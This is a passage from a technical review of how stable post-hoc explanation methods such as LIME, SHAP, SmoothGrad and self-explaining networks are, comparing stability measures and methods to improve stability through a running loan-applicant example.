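|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | Worst neighbour, raw ratio | Gradient-based methods | LIME, occlusion |
| *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* | Percentage change relative to the model's representation or output | SmoothGrad | The other explainers |
| *OpenXAI* | Percentage change, Framingham data | Integrated Gradients, gradient saliency | SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP |
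| Vascotto and colleagues | Order of features among realistic neighbours, Adult data | DeepLIFT, LRP | Integrated Gradients |
| Conti and colleagues | Repeated runs on one input | SHAP | DiCE |

LIME does not rank first in any of these comparisons, and results from both 2018 and 2022 support the finding that plain gradients are more stable than LIME and SHAP. Most of the other results are compatible even where they differ. SHAP can be very consistent from run to run and still change a lot from Anna to Ben, and Integrated Gradients can rank above LIME but below DeepLIFT.

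Both studies used the same measures but got conflicting results for SmoothGrad. In Myana and colleagues' tests on images, SmoothGrad's rank also depended on the measure. A bank that wants to know how stable its explanations are would have to test its own explainer and settings on its own model and applicants.

There is also no agreed way to choose between the measures. According to *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024), the first attempt to test the measures themselves compared the 2018 ratio with the sensitivity measures of Yeh and colleagues and reached no clear result. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a large benchmark, includes the ratio, the sensitivity measures and the three relative measures.

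### Explanations of text

Similarity is harder to judge for text, both between inputs and between explanations. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) replaced words with close alternatives, looking for the edits that changed LIME's explanation the most without changing the predicted class. They used DistilBERT, a small language model they had trained to classify short texts, including descriptions of medical symptoms.

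An explanation counted as unstable if its similarity to the original fell below a threshold. For the symptom descriptions, with a threshold of 50%, the results depend almost entirely on how one measures similarity. The last column shows the results when a synonym counts as a partial match.

| Similarity measure | Unstable | Unstable, counting synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Same word at the same position (a version of Kendall's tau) | 100% | 96% |
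| Share of words in common (Jaccard index) | 98% | 8% |
| Shifts in rank (Spearman's footrule) | 92% | 0% |
| Overlap with most weight on the top words | 24% | 24% |
| Overlap with more even weights | 8% | 0% |

Synonyms matter because LIME's features are the words themselves. When an edit replaces "vomit" with "puked", "vomit" can't appear in the new explanation, and a strict comparison counts it as lost even if "puked" takes its place. In that example, "heartburn" was the most important word in both explanations, yet their similarity was 0.10 on one measure and 0.90 on another.

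Burger and colleagues attribute the result in the first row mainly to LIME's random sampling, not to the edits. Some of the edited texts are also poor neighbours of the originals. One edit changes a patient's "pain relievers" to "agony relievers", which hardly anyone would write.

In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied SHAP to three language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They averaged the similarity between explanations over all pairs of reviews with the same label, then replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms and recalculated the average. For BERT, the average on one test set fell from 0.110 to 0.095, or 14%. For RoBERTa, it fell by about 10%.

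This is a weak test of stability. Two positive reviews may have nothing else in common, so there is little reason to expect similar explanations, and the low averages do not show that the explanations are unstable. Comparing each review with its own paraphrase would be more relevant.

Research on conversations with language models has begun to include paraphrases too. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tests a method for finding the parts of a conversation that led a model to give an unsafe answer. After the researchers paraphrased the user's messages, the method's score for picking out the right messages fell from 61.9 to 46.9 out of 100, while its score for finding the right passages fell only from 91.4 to 88.0. These scores measure agreement with labelled evidence, so they miss some instability, such as when the method switches from one wrong message to another.

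## Is an unstable explanation the fault of the method or of the model?

Either the method or the model can be at fault, and the stability ratio alone does not show which. A high ratio can come from random sampling, from how the explainer builds explanations, or from a model that behaves differently for the two inputs.

### Random sampling

LIME's explanations vary between runs even for the same person, so its stability ratio grows without limit as two applicants get closer. Averaging several runs reduces this variation slowly, because the average of n runs varies 1/√n times as much as a single run. Suppose two runs for the same person typically differ by 0.05. To bring the ratio due to noise down to about 1, the bank has to average 25 runs per person if the applicants are 0.01 apart, and 2,500 runs if they are 0.001 apart.

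The noise can change which features an explanation contains. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang ran LIME 100 times on one record from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 altered copies per run and five features per explanation. LIME consistently selected only three features, and their order varied. Counterfactual explainers such as DiCE can be just as noisy. Conti and colleagues compared DiCE with an explainer that returned random numbers, using a random forest on one of their datasets. For 82% of inputs, the random explainer had at least as many reliably ranked features as DiCE.

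*Green LIME* (2025) describes this instability as the most frequent criticism of LIME. Fixing the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws, makes repeated runs identical but can hide the instability. Anna and Ben then get much the same random draws, so their explanations may look alike even though a different seed could have given both a different main reason. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) therefore treats agreement between repeated runs as worth measuring separately.

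*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows how to separate noise in the explanation method from other causes of instability. The researchers trained 20 neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and explained them with Kernel SHAP. For 380 of 435 pairs of features, the order of importance flipped more than 10% of the time. They then explained a single network repeatedly, changing only the random sample of background records that Kernel SHAP uses to fill in missing features. The explanations varied about eight times as much between networks as between background samples. A bank can use the same control for similar applicants by computing Anna's explanation twice, with different background samples, before comparing it with Ben's.

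### The explainer's construction

Explainers can also create jumps that the model doesn't have, even without randomness. For tabular data, LIME can sort each feature's values into bins, such as low and high income. Khan and colleagues point out that two people who share all their bins then get the same explanation, provided LIME draws enough copies. But two people on either side of a bin's edge may get completely different explanations, however close they are.

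Suppose a model's score equals income, applicants' incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and LIME splits income into two bins at 0.5. LIME's weight for a person's bin is the average score inside the bin minus the average score outside it. This weight is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 for someone at 0.499 and +0.5 for someone at 0.501. The weights differ by 1 and the incomes by 0.002, so the stability ratio is 1 / 0.002 = 500, even though the model is linear. Bins can also make the ratio misleadingly low, because everyone below 0.5 gets the same explanation even if the model's score jumps at 0.3.

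Sometimes the instability depends on what an explainer is meant to describe. In the earlier example of the bank that checks gaps between declared and recorded income, the model is |x₁ − x₂|, and the gradients for the applicants at (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50) give a ratio of 200. If SHAP treats missing incomes as zero, its attributions for the same two applicants are (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), which give a ratio of 1. Both explainers are exact. The gradient describes the effect of a small change, which reverses at the line x₁ = x₂, while SHAP divides the score, which is only 0.01 for both applicants, between the two incomes. The main reason still switches from declared to recorded income, but the ratio stays low because the attributions are so small.

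Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, reach a similar conclusion from an experiment with chest X-rays. They trained three image classifiers and compared the explanations before and after fine-tuning, a further round of training. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three classifiers got right both times. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both use gradients to map the important regions of an image, but combine the gradients differently. The table shows how much the regions from before and after fine-tuning overlapped, where 1 means they stayed the same.

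| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks swap places, although Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal. ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods, so the network seems to matter too. The experiment compares explanations across training instead of across similar inputs, so it supports the point about L-stability only by analogy.

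### A winding decision boundary

In *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, Thibault Laugel and colleagues object that the 2018 measure cannot distinguish an erratic explainer from a complicated model. They describe three nearby instances, a, b and c, with very different counterfactual explanations. The explanations for a and b differ because the two instances are near different parts of the decision boundary, while those for a and c differ because the classifier does not seem robust there. The explainer may be working correctly in both cases, so they treat a high value only as information about how the boundary varies.

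The earlier example of the lender that refuses medium-sized loans shows the same problem, because an explainer that always finds the closest counterfactual must give opposite advice on either side of the middle of the refused range.

The distances to the counterfactuals can still reveal a faulty search. If Ben's counterfactual is 0.10 from him and Anna is 0.01 from Ben, his counterfactual is at most 0.11 from her. If the bank gives Anna a counterfactual 0.30 away, its search has missed a closer one, whatever the shape of the boundary. But if her counterfactual is 0.105 away and in the opposite direction, both explanations may be right.

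Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already asked whether explanations should be robust when the model is not. They think there is probably no absolute answer. For debugging, they don't require robustness, since even the noise has to be traced. If the aim is to understand both the model and the phenomenon behind the data, they want the explanation to focus on what the model uses consistently, and it may then have to be even more robust than the model.

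This answer suits a researcher looking for what Hancox-Li calls real patterns, but it is harder to defend for a refused applicant. If an explanation is more stable than the model because it leaves out the model's quirks, it may also leave out the quirk that got her refused. L-stability is a reasonable goal for describing how the model generally treats applicants like her, but not necessarily for explaining why it refused her.

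### The same explanation for everyone

A low L can also be misleading. Laugel and colleagues, like Yeh and colleagues, object that an explainer can get a perfect L of 0 by giving everyone the same explanation, however wrong it is. On a linear model, though, an L of 0 is appropriate for gradient explanations, because the same gradient is correct for everyone.

Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, tested this objection with Fake-CAM, a fixed map that marks the whole image as important except the top-left corner. Its stability ratio was 0, better than those of seven genuine explainers. It also scored best on a faithfulness test that measures how much the model's confidence drops when the image is weighted by the explanation. Fake-CAM's map keeps almost the entire image, so the confidence barely drops.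 Adding a second measure therefore helps only if that measure can detect an uninformative explanation.

Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, combine stability with sensitivity, meaning that explanations for different possible outputs should differ. For a single image of a digit, they compare the explanations for all ten digits the model could have recognised. Their combined score is 1 if these explanations are the same apart from their scale, and can reach √10, or about 3.16, if they are as distinct as possible. A uniform map like Fake-CAM's therefore gets a low score, but an explainer that produces the same ten distinct maps for every image could still get a high one.

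### Explainer astuteness

Khan and colleagues approach the question by asking how stable explanations have to be if the model is smooth. Their measure, astuteness, is the probability that

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ λ · ‖x − x′‖

for two randomly drawn inputs x and x′ that are at most r apart. The evaluator chooses λ and r. If 920 out of 1,000 pairs of nearby applicants satisfy the condition, astuteness is about 0.92. An explainer that gives everyone the same explanation has an astuteness of 1 for any λ, so the definition alone does not solve that problem. What it adds is a link to the model.

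One of their theorems concerns SHAP. Let K be a limit on how fast the model's score changes with the input, and suppose the score stays within this limit for at least a share 1 − α of nearby pairs. With d features and straight-line distance, SHAP's astuteness is then at least 1 − β for

λ = 2√d · K,

where β is at least as large as α. The reasoning has three steps:

1. SHAP's attribution for a feature is an average of differences between two scores, one with the feature and one without it.
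2. Between Anna and Ben, each of the two scores changes by at most K times the distance between them, so each attribution changes by at most 2K times that distance.
3. If all d attributions change by that much, the whole explanation changes by √d times as much.

For a model with four features and a K of 0.5, SHAP's explanations change by at most twice the distance between two applicants. With 784 pixels and the same K, the limit is 28 times the distance, so the guarantee is much weaker for images.

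The theorem covers exact SHAP values, not the sampled approximations that people normally use, and it assumes that SHAP replaces missing features with zeros. The model therefore has to be smooth for these artificial inputs too. Khan and colleagues say that β approaches α if such inputs are rare in the data, but this is doubtful, because a model can be smooth for every realistic applicant and still behave erratically for applicants with an income of zero. If the data contain hardly any such applicants, α won't reflect the erratic behavior. The argument is much safer if the model stays within the limit everywhere.

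Khan and colleagues prove similar results for explainers that remove one feature at a time and for RISE, which averages the model's output over random subsets that include a feature, but not for gradients. The score |x₁ − x₂| never changes by more than 1.41 times the distance between two applicants, so SHAP's L is at most 4, but the gradient's stability ratio has no upper limit. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* multiplies the model's sensitivity by the explainer's sensitivity to the model's output. This doesn't help here either, because the two applicants with opposite gradients have the same output, and no finite sensitivity to the output can account for the difference.

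Khan and colleagues trained the same four-layer network with a strict limit on its smoothness, a looser limit and no limit. Under the strict limit, all three explainers reached an astuteness of 1 at lower values of λ. They also compared the predicted minimum with the measured astuteness for four kinds of model on seven datasets. The measured value was always higher, by an average of 0.003 to 0.761 over the range of λ, so the guarantee held but was often very loose. They set r to the median distance between training records, so half of all pairs counted as nearby and the results show little about near-identical applicants.

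Stability depended on the explainer as well as the model. RISE was consistently less astute than SHAP on the datasets where the two were compared. On HELOC, LIME was more stable than SHAP with a neural network (astuteness averaged over λ was 0.506 for LIME and 0.130 for SHAP) but less stable with a logistic regression (0.045 for LIME and 0.177 for SHAP).

### Local Surrogate Stability

Xu-Darme and colleagues wanted a measure that does not penalise a correct explainer for an unstable model. Their Local Surrogate Stability, or LSS, treats each attribution as a list of slopes and uses it to predict the model's score nearby:

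E_x(z) = f(x) + e(x) · (z − x).

It then compares the predictions from x and x′ at the point m halfway between them:

LSS(x) = max |E_x(m) − E_x′(m)| / ‖x − x′‖.

The two applicants with opposite gradients have equal scores and a stability ratio of 200, but this pair adds nothing to LSS. At the midpoint between them, (0.495, 0.495), each applicant's score and gradient predict the same score, 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. LSS doesn't penalize the difference between their gradients because the model's slope really has changed.

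Over all her neighbours, the first applicant's LSS under the gradient explainer is about 1.41, while her stability ratio approaches 400. But an explainer that returns only zeros also gets an LSS of 1.41 for her. LSS does distinguish the two explainers for applicants far from the line x₁ = x₂, where the gradient gets 0 and the all-zero explainer still gets 1.41.

Xu-Darme and colleagues tested LSS on 50 photographs, with 50 neighbours for each. Fake-CAM, which had a perfect stability ratio, had the worst LSS, at 3.70. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did best among the genuine explainers, partly because LSS treats attributions as slopes, which is what gradients are. LSS also depended less on the choice of neighbours than the stability ratio did. When the researchers switched from random neighbours to ones that lowered the model's score, the correlation between the old and new results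 was 0.83 for LSS and 0.68 for the stability ratio.

In October 2025, *There is More to Attention* reported both measures for vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and use "attention" weights to combine information from them. The table shows the results for photographs of Mexican buildings. Lower values are better, and RFEM and RFEM-Class are the paper's own methods.

| Explainer | What it uses | Stability ratio | LSS |
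|---|---|---|---|
| RFEM | The strongest attention weights | 1.76 | 0.0019 |
| Attention Rollout | All attention weights | 2.34 | 0.0019 |
| RFEM-Class | RFEM with gradients | 3.59 | 0.0019 |
| SAW | Attention weights and gradients | 3.79 | 0.0019 |
| AttnLRP | LRP adapted to transformers | 6.11 | 0.0021 |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and one layer's attention | 6.22 | 0.0050 |
| Gradient × Relevance | Gradients and relevance scores | 13.51 | 0.0020 |

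The stability ratio is almost eight times as high for Gradient × Relevance as for RFEM, but their LSS is nearly the same, and only Grad-CAM has a clearly worse LSS. Most of the differences in the stability ratio may therefore come from the model rather than from faults in the explainers. Alternatively, the attributions may be so small compared with the model's real slopes that the predictions based on them are almost flat. LSS would then mostly measure how much the model's score varies between the two images, which is the same for every explainer. The table does not show which explanation is right.

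### Accurate but unstable

*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* compares explainers on models simple enough that the correct attributions are known. In a logistic regression, the log-odds are a weighted sum, so each feature's contribution is its weight times its value. The study covers LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces a feature's value with other people's values and averages the change in the output. The table gives averages over 20 datasets for logistic regression.

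| Measure | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the correct attributions | 0.702 | 0.598 | 0.646 |
| Agreement with the correct order of features | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Stability ratio (lower is more stable) | 2.17 | 0.172 | 0.191 |

LIME came closest to the correct values and narrowly led on a second similarity measure, but it was by far the least stable. The model's log-odds change at a constant rate, so a winding decision boundary cannot explain this instability. The correct attributions for two inputs differ by at most the largest weight times the distance between the inputs. LIME's much higher ratio therefore probably comes from its sampling, construction or attribution scale.

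One explainer can be more accurate than another but less stable. Suppose the correct attribution for income is −0.30 for both Anna and Ben. One explainer gives −0.25 for Anna and −0.35 for Ben, and another gives −0.10 for both. The first is off by only 0.05 for each person, compared with 0.20 for the second, but it gives Anna and Ben different attributions.

The study overstates its finding when it calls accuracy and robustness "orthogonal". If every attribution is within 0.05 of the correct value, Anna's and Ben's attributions for income can differ by at most 0.10 plus the true difference. LIME's lead also depends on how the features are scaled. When the researchers rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 instead of standardising it, LIME fell behind SHAP on both similarity measures. The stability test used only three noisy copies of each record, and the noise typically shifted each feature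 by about one standard deviation, so the copies were not close to the originals.

### What can one infer from the ratio?

A high L shows that explanations change quickly somewhere near the input, but it isn't enough to show that the explainer is at fault. If two runs for Anna differ as much as her explanation differs from Ben's, the ratio mostly measures noise. If a model has four features and a known K of 0.5, it can account for a SHAP ratio of at most 2, so a ratio of 50 probably comes from the approximation or the software. For gradients, a high ratio with a low LSS suggests that the explanation reflects a real change in the model's gradient. Even then, Anna's explanation may not hold for people slightly different from her.

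A low L shows only that the explanation changes little between similar applicants, provided the search for neighbours was thorough. This may be because the model is smooth, because the applicants fall in the same bins, or because the explainer ignores its input. The bank can test for the last two by comparing explanations for pairs of applicants whom it knows the model treats differently. For example, if the model applies a special rule to incomes below €2,403, the explanations for Anna at €2,400 and Ben at €2,405 should differ. If the explainer gives them the same reasons, it has missed the rule.

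## How can explanations be made more stable?

A bank can make explanations more stable in two main ways. It can train a model whose explanations differ only slightly between similar applicants, or it can keep its model and use an explainer that smooths out abrupt changes. The first may make the model less accurate, and the second may make the explanation less faithful to the model.

### Self-explaining networks

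Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, took the first approach. They start from a linear model, which is easy to explain but can't capture complicated patterns, and let its weights depend on the input:

f(x) = θ(x) · x.

A neural network computes the list of weights θ(x) separately for each person. These weights serve as the explanation. The bank doesn't need a separate explainer because the model uses the same weights to make its prediction.

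This form alone explains very little. Suppose Anna's income is 0.5 and her savings are 0.4, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and her score is 0.41. Weights of 0.82 for income and 0 for savings produce that score, but so do weights of 0 and 1.025. A flexible network could use the first pair for Anna and the second for Ben. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that, without further constraints, the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. They therefore want the weights to change slowly between neighbouring inputs.

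For images, where a single pixel means little, the network replaces the raw features with a small number of concepts h(x), so that f(x) = θ(x) · h(x). It learns these concepts during training, which rewards it for keeping enough information to reconstruct the image and for using few concepts at a time. People can interpret a concept by looking at the training images that activate it most. In a network for handwritten digits, one concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s.

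The stability condition compares the change in the weights with the change in the concepts:

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ for every x close to x₀.

L-stability divides by the change in the input instead. The two conditions are the same if the concepts are the input features, as in the COMPAS experiments. Otherwise, the new condition allows the weights to change abruptly between two near-identical images if the concepts do.

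### A penalty that can miss instability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not enforce this condition directly. They reason that if the weights were constant around an input, they would equal the slope of the score with respect to the concepts. During training, they therefore penalise

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖,

where ∇f is the gradient of the score and J lists how fast each concept changes with each feature. A setting λ determines how much this penalty counts relative to prediction errors. They call it a "proxy condition", and it can be zero even when the weights are unstable.

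The earlier model |x₁ − x₂|, which flags gaps between declared and recorded income, is an example. Let the concepts be the two incomes, with weights (1, −1) if the declared income is higher and (−1, 1) if it is lower. The weighted sum then equals |x₁ − x₂|. The weights also equal the gradient, so the penalty is zero everywhere except on the line x₁ = x₂, where there is no gradient. But the weights flip at that line, so the stability ratio for the two mirror-image applicants is still 200.

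The penalty can also miss instability in smooth models. When the concepts are the features, the penalty measures how fast the weights change multiplied by the features, as the gradient of θ(x) · x shows. If the bank has standardised its data so that an average applicant has a value of 0 for every feature, the penalty is zero for that applicant, however fast the weights change near them. The penalty also misses instability in a model whose score is ‖x‖, the length of the vector x, and whose weights are x / ‖x‖. It is zero everywhere except at the origin, but for someone 0.01 from the origin the weights have an L of at least 100.

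### How well self-explaining networks work

Despite this weakness, the penalty improved stability in practice and reduced accuracy only slightly. On the MNIST digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty. On COMPAS, the self-explaining network reached 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. Both figures are fairly low because the data contain identical records with different outcomes. This comparison doesn't show how much the penalty reduced accuracy, since the network is a more flexible model than logistic regression. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola varied the penalty on COMPAS and breast cancer data, they found a trade-off between stability and accuracy, although adding some penalty often improved accuracy, probably by limiting overfitting.

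The networks' own explanations were consistently more stable than those of LIME, SHAP and the other separate explainers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could search more thoroughly for neighbours with very different explanations in their own networks, by following the slope of the ratio, so a weak search does not account for the difference. But the numbers are not directly comparable when a network learns its own concepts, because its ratio divides by the change in those concepts, while the other explainers' ratios divide by the change in pixels.

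One of their examples concerns two COMPAS defendants whose records differ only in recorded race. With the penalty, the network's explanations for the two are consistent, and without it they are less so. Race can still affect the scores when the weights are consistent. If the weight for race is 0.3 for both defendants, and the feature is 1 for one and 0 for the other, race adds 0.3 to the first score and nothing to the second.

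Later researchers have criticised the networks mainly for their accuracy. *Q-SENN* (2023), which proposes a successor, describes the original as not accurate enough and not applicable to complex datasets beyond MNIST. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did test their network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It classified 78.56% of the images correctly, which they considered normal for a network of that size.

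*Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) applies this design to a system that learns by trial and error how to share out a mobile network's capacity. However, the paper's formula for L uses the change in the model's output in the numerator instead of the change in the weights, so a model could get a low value even if its explanations varied widely.

### Training an ordinary network to be easier to explain

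Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, keep the network's usual design and change only its training. Their method, ExpO, has two versions:

- **ExpO-Fidelity** samples points around each training record, fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs for those points, and penalises the network for whatever the sum gets wrong. The network learns to be nearly linear around each record, which is what explainers like LIME assume.
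- **ExpO-Stability** penalises any change in the output around a training record, so the network learns to be nearly flat there.

The flat version makes sense for images, where slight changes to the pixels shouldn't affect the decision. It is a poor choice for loans, because a score should normally rise with income, but a flat model's gradient is zero for every feature.

ExpO samples points at some distance from the record, so it can detect a nearby kink that the self-explaining network's penalty misses. No weighted sum fits |x₁ − x₂| on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂, so ExpO-Fidelity penalises the model around every applicant whose neighbourhood crosses that line.

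In a 2019 workshop version of the paper, the researchers report that ExpO improved the accuracy of local explanations by at least 25% on several UCI datasets and a medical dataset. On the medical data, ExpO-Fidelity made LIME's explanations vary about 80% less between neighbours, and the network's accuracy was 83.4% with it and 83.0% without it. On MNIST, ExpO-Stability reduced the variation in saliency maps from 6.94 to 0.0008, and accuracy stayed at 99%. Ordinary penalties on large weights barely affected the stability of LIME's explanations, although Meyer and colleagues found that such penalties made gradients much more consistent after retraining.

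Plumb and colleagues also compared ExpO with a self-explaining network on breast cancer data. ExpO was 99% accurate and the self-explaining network 92%. When they strengthened ExpO's penalty until its accuracy also fell to 92%, LIME's explanations of the ExpO network varied about 30 times less than its explanations of the self-explaining one. But a self-explaining network doesn't need LIME, because its own weights serve as explanations. Those weights predicted nearby scores more accurately than LIME did on the heavily penalised ExpO network (an error of 0.000031 compared with 0.0035), but they varied more between neighbours (0.0021 compared with 0.000024).

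In a user study, participants changed the features of a house to reach a target price, guided by explanations of the model. Most of those who preferred the ExpO model said its explanations predicted the price changes better. Most of those who preferred the ordinary model cared more about how quickly they reached the target.

### Averaging over noisy copies

A bank can change the explainer instead of retraining its model. SmoothGrad, for example, averages gradients over copies of the input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each feature. C-LIME, a simplified LIME for numerical features, fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs for the same kind of noisy copies. Unlike LIME, it doesn't sort features into bins, give more weight to copies closer to the input, or limit the number of features.

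*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves that with infinitely many copies, both methods return the same attribution. For each feature, it is

(covariance between the score and the feature among the copies) / σ².

If copies with higher incomes tend to have higher scores, income gets a positive number. C-LIME therefore computes the average gradient without access to the model's internals.

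Averaging limits L because neighbours share most of their noisy copies. Anna's copies form a cloud around her and Ben's form a cloud around him. If Anna and Ben are close together, the clouds overlap almost completely, and the overlapping part contributes the same gradients to both averages. The limit follows in three steps:

1. The explanation for x is the integral of ∇f(a) · p(a) over all points a, where p is the bell curve around x. The explanation for x′ uses the bell curve p′ around x′.
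2. If no gradient is longer than G, the two explanations differ by at most G times the integral of |p(a) − p′(a)|.
3. For two bell curves of width σ, that integral is at most √(2/π) · ‖x − x′‖ / σ, or about 0.80 · ‖x − x′‖ / σ.

L is therefore at most 0.80 · G / σ, regardless of the number of features.

The paper's limit on L, G / (2σ), is too low because its proof replaces the integral in step 2 with the total variation distance, which is only half as large. The function f(x) = |x| is a counterexample. Its gradient is never longer than 1, so the stated limit is 0.50 / σ, but its smoothed gradient has a slope of 0.80 / σ at zero. With the missing factor of two, the proof gives G / σ, which is correct but slightly higher than necessary. The main conclusion, that smoothing guarantees a finite L, still holds.

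For the bank that checks incomes, G is 1.41. With σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad gives the applicant at (0.50, 0.49) an attribution of (0.056, −0.056) and her mirror image (−0.056, 0.056). The stability ratio drops from 200 to 11.3, which equals the corrected limit; the published limit would be 7.1. The attributions also shrink to about 6% of the gradients. They reasonably describe what happens within about 0.1 of each applicant, because the slopes on the two sides of the line nearly cancel, but they greatly understate the effect of a very small change.

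As with LIME, using a limited number of copies adds random variation. If SmoothGrad draws 100 separate copies for each of these two applicants, chance typically contributes about 14 to the stability ratio, and reducing that to 1 takes about 20,000 copies per person. Using the same noise for both applicants helps, but when the gradients jump, their average over a finite number of copies still jumps, in smaller steps.

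Fewer copies are enough for a smooth model, meaning one without kinks. The paper tested small networks of this kind on data about bankruptcies and online shopping. SmoothGrad and C-LIME gave nearly the same attributions with as few as 100 copies, and SmoothGrad's explanations for neighbouring inputs stopped getting more similar after about 200. C-LIME needed more copies and remained somewhat less stable. Smaller values of σ needed fewer copies in these tests, although they weaken the guarantee, which also has to cover models that change abruptly within a small area.

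### Ignoring features whose effect changes direction

When a feature helps some nearby people and harms others, averaging can give it a small weight whose sign may be due to chance. Dhurandhar, Ramamurthy and colleagues (*Locally Invariant Explanations*, 2023) consider this a serious problem for recourse, because one applicant might be told to raise their income and a very similar one to lower it. Their method, LINEX, gives such a feature a weight of zero.

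LINEX starts with altered copies of the input, as LIME does, and draws two random samples from them. It assigns each sample to a player in a game. Each player chooses a weight between −γ and γ for every feature, and the explanation is the sum of the two players' weights. The players take turns adjusting their weights so that the sum fits their own sample as well as possible.

Suppose the best weight for income is 0.3 in the first sample and −0.1 in the second. The first player keeps raising its weight and the second keeps lowering its own until they reach γ and −γ, which add up to zero. If the best weights are 0.3 and 0.1 instead, the first player still ends at γ, but the second stops at 0.1 − γ, so the sum is 0.1. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that, for independent features, the sum is always the median of the two best weights and zero, provided a separate limit on the total size of the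 weights doesn't interfere. With three samples, the sum is the median of the three best weights.

This makes large random swings less likely but doesn't guarantee a finite L, since the samples are still random. In the results below, variation is the average difference between the attributions of neighbouring test records, without dividing by the distance between them. Error is the average gap between the model's output and the explanation's prediction for the same input. MAPLE and MeLIME are variants of LIME that use more realistic neighbours. LINEX used the same neighbours as the method in each row.

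| Dataset | Method replaced by LINEX | Variation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | LIME | 0.319 → 0.044 | 0.015 → 0.013 |
| Iris flowers | MAPLE | 0.261 → 0.026 | 0.009 → 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | MeLIME | 0.014 → 0.006 | 0.100 → 0.090 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing images | MeLIME | 0.007 → 0.002 | 0.001 → 0.100 |

Averaging LIME's results over the two samples lowered the variation on the Iris data only to 0.143, so the game does more than average out noise. The error on Fashion-MNIST rose a hundredfold, but this overstates MeLIME's advantage. MeLIME's explanations matched the image itself almost perfectly, but when Dhurandhar and colleagues used each explanation to predict the model's outputs for neighbouring images, MeLIME's error was only slightly lower than LINEX's (0.277 against 0.304).

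LINEX queries the model as often as LIME does but takes about 2.5 times as long to run. Experts at a large financial institution checked its explanations of a model that detects fraudulent invoices and judged that the attributions made sense for 913 of 1,000 invoices. The clearest improvement over LIME was often in the direction of the effects. For example, a low score on an index of countries implies a high risk of fraud. LINEX gave this index a negative weight for most invoices, but LIME often gave it a positive one.

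### One explanation for a group of similar people

Another option is to average the explanations of similar people and give all of them the result. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, divide a dataset into groups in the following way:

1. Choose some records at random as centres and assign every other record to the nearest centre.
2. Explain each record using only the records in its group as background data.
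3. Average the explanations within each group.
4. Change the centres so that explanations within a group become more alike, and repeat from step 2 until there is no further improvement.

They tested CohEx with SHAP on a model that predicts bicycle rentals. Adding a random record to a group changed the group's explanation by 0.10 on their measure, compared with 2.60 when they skipped the repeated recalculation in step 2. The groups were much less stable. On a scale where 100% means that repeated runs produce identical groups and 0% is the level expected by chance, CohEx scored 44%, while a rival method that splits the data with a decision tree scored 100%.

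Everyone in a group receives the same explanation, but explanations change abruptly at the border between two groups, as they do at the edges of LIME's bins. Running the method again might also move the border. Meng and colleagues list unstable groups and long computing time among the method's limitations.

### Entropy-regularised integrated gradients

The most stable explainer in recent tests on images is a variant of Integrated Gradients that Myana and colleagues call ERIG, for "entropy-regularized integrated gradients". Both methods follow a straight path from a black image to the input and divide each change in the model's score among the pixels. Integrated Gradients does so roughly in proportion to the gradient. In ERIG, feature i receives the share

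exp(gᵢ² / τ) / (sum of exp(gⱼ² / τ) over all features j),

where gᵢ is the gradient for that feature and τ is a setting called the temperature. If two features have gradients of 2 and 1, their shares are 73% and 27% at τ = 3. At τ = 30 they are about 52% and 48%. A higher temperature therefore makes the explanation less sensitive to the gradients and more stable, but also less informative.

Making explanations more stable can remove useful information, as the example of the bank that checks incomes shows. With zero income as the starting point, Integrated Gradients gives the two mirror-image applicants (0.50, −0.49) and (−0.49, 0.50), a stability ratio of 99. ERIG squares the gradients, which removes the sign, so both applicants get (0.005, 0.005). The ratio is then zero, but neither applicant can tell from this explanation which of their two incomes is too high.

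Myana and colleagues prove a limit on how much ERIG's attributions can change. Let L_f be the largest length of the model's gradient, L_g the fastest rate at which the gradient changes, and D the distance from the black image to the input. For small changes to the input, the attributions change by at most about

L_f + ½ · L_g · D + L_f² · L_g · D / (2τ)

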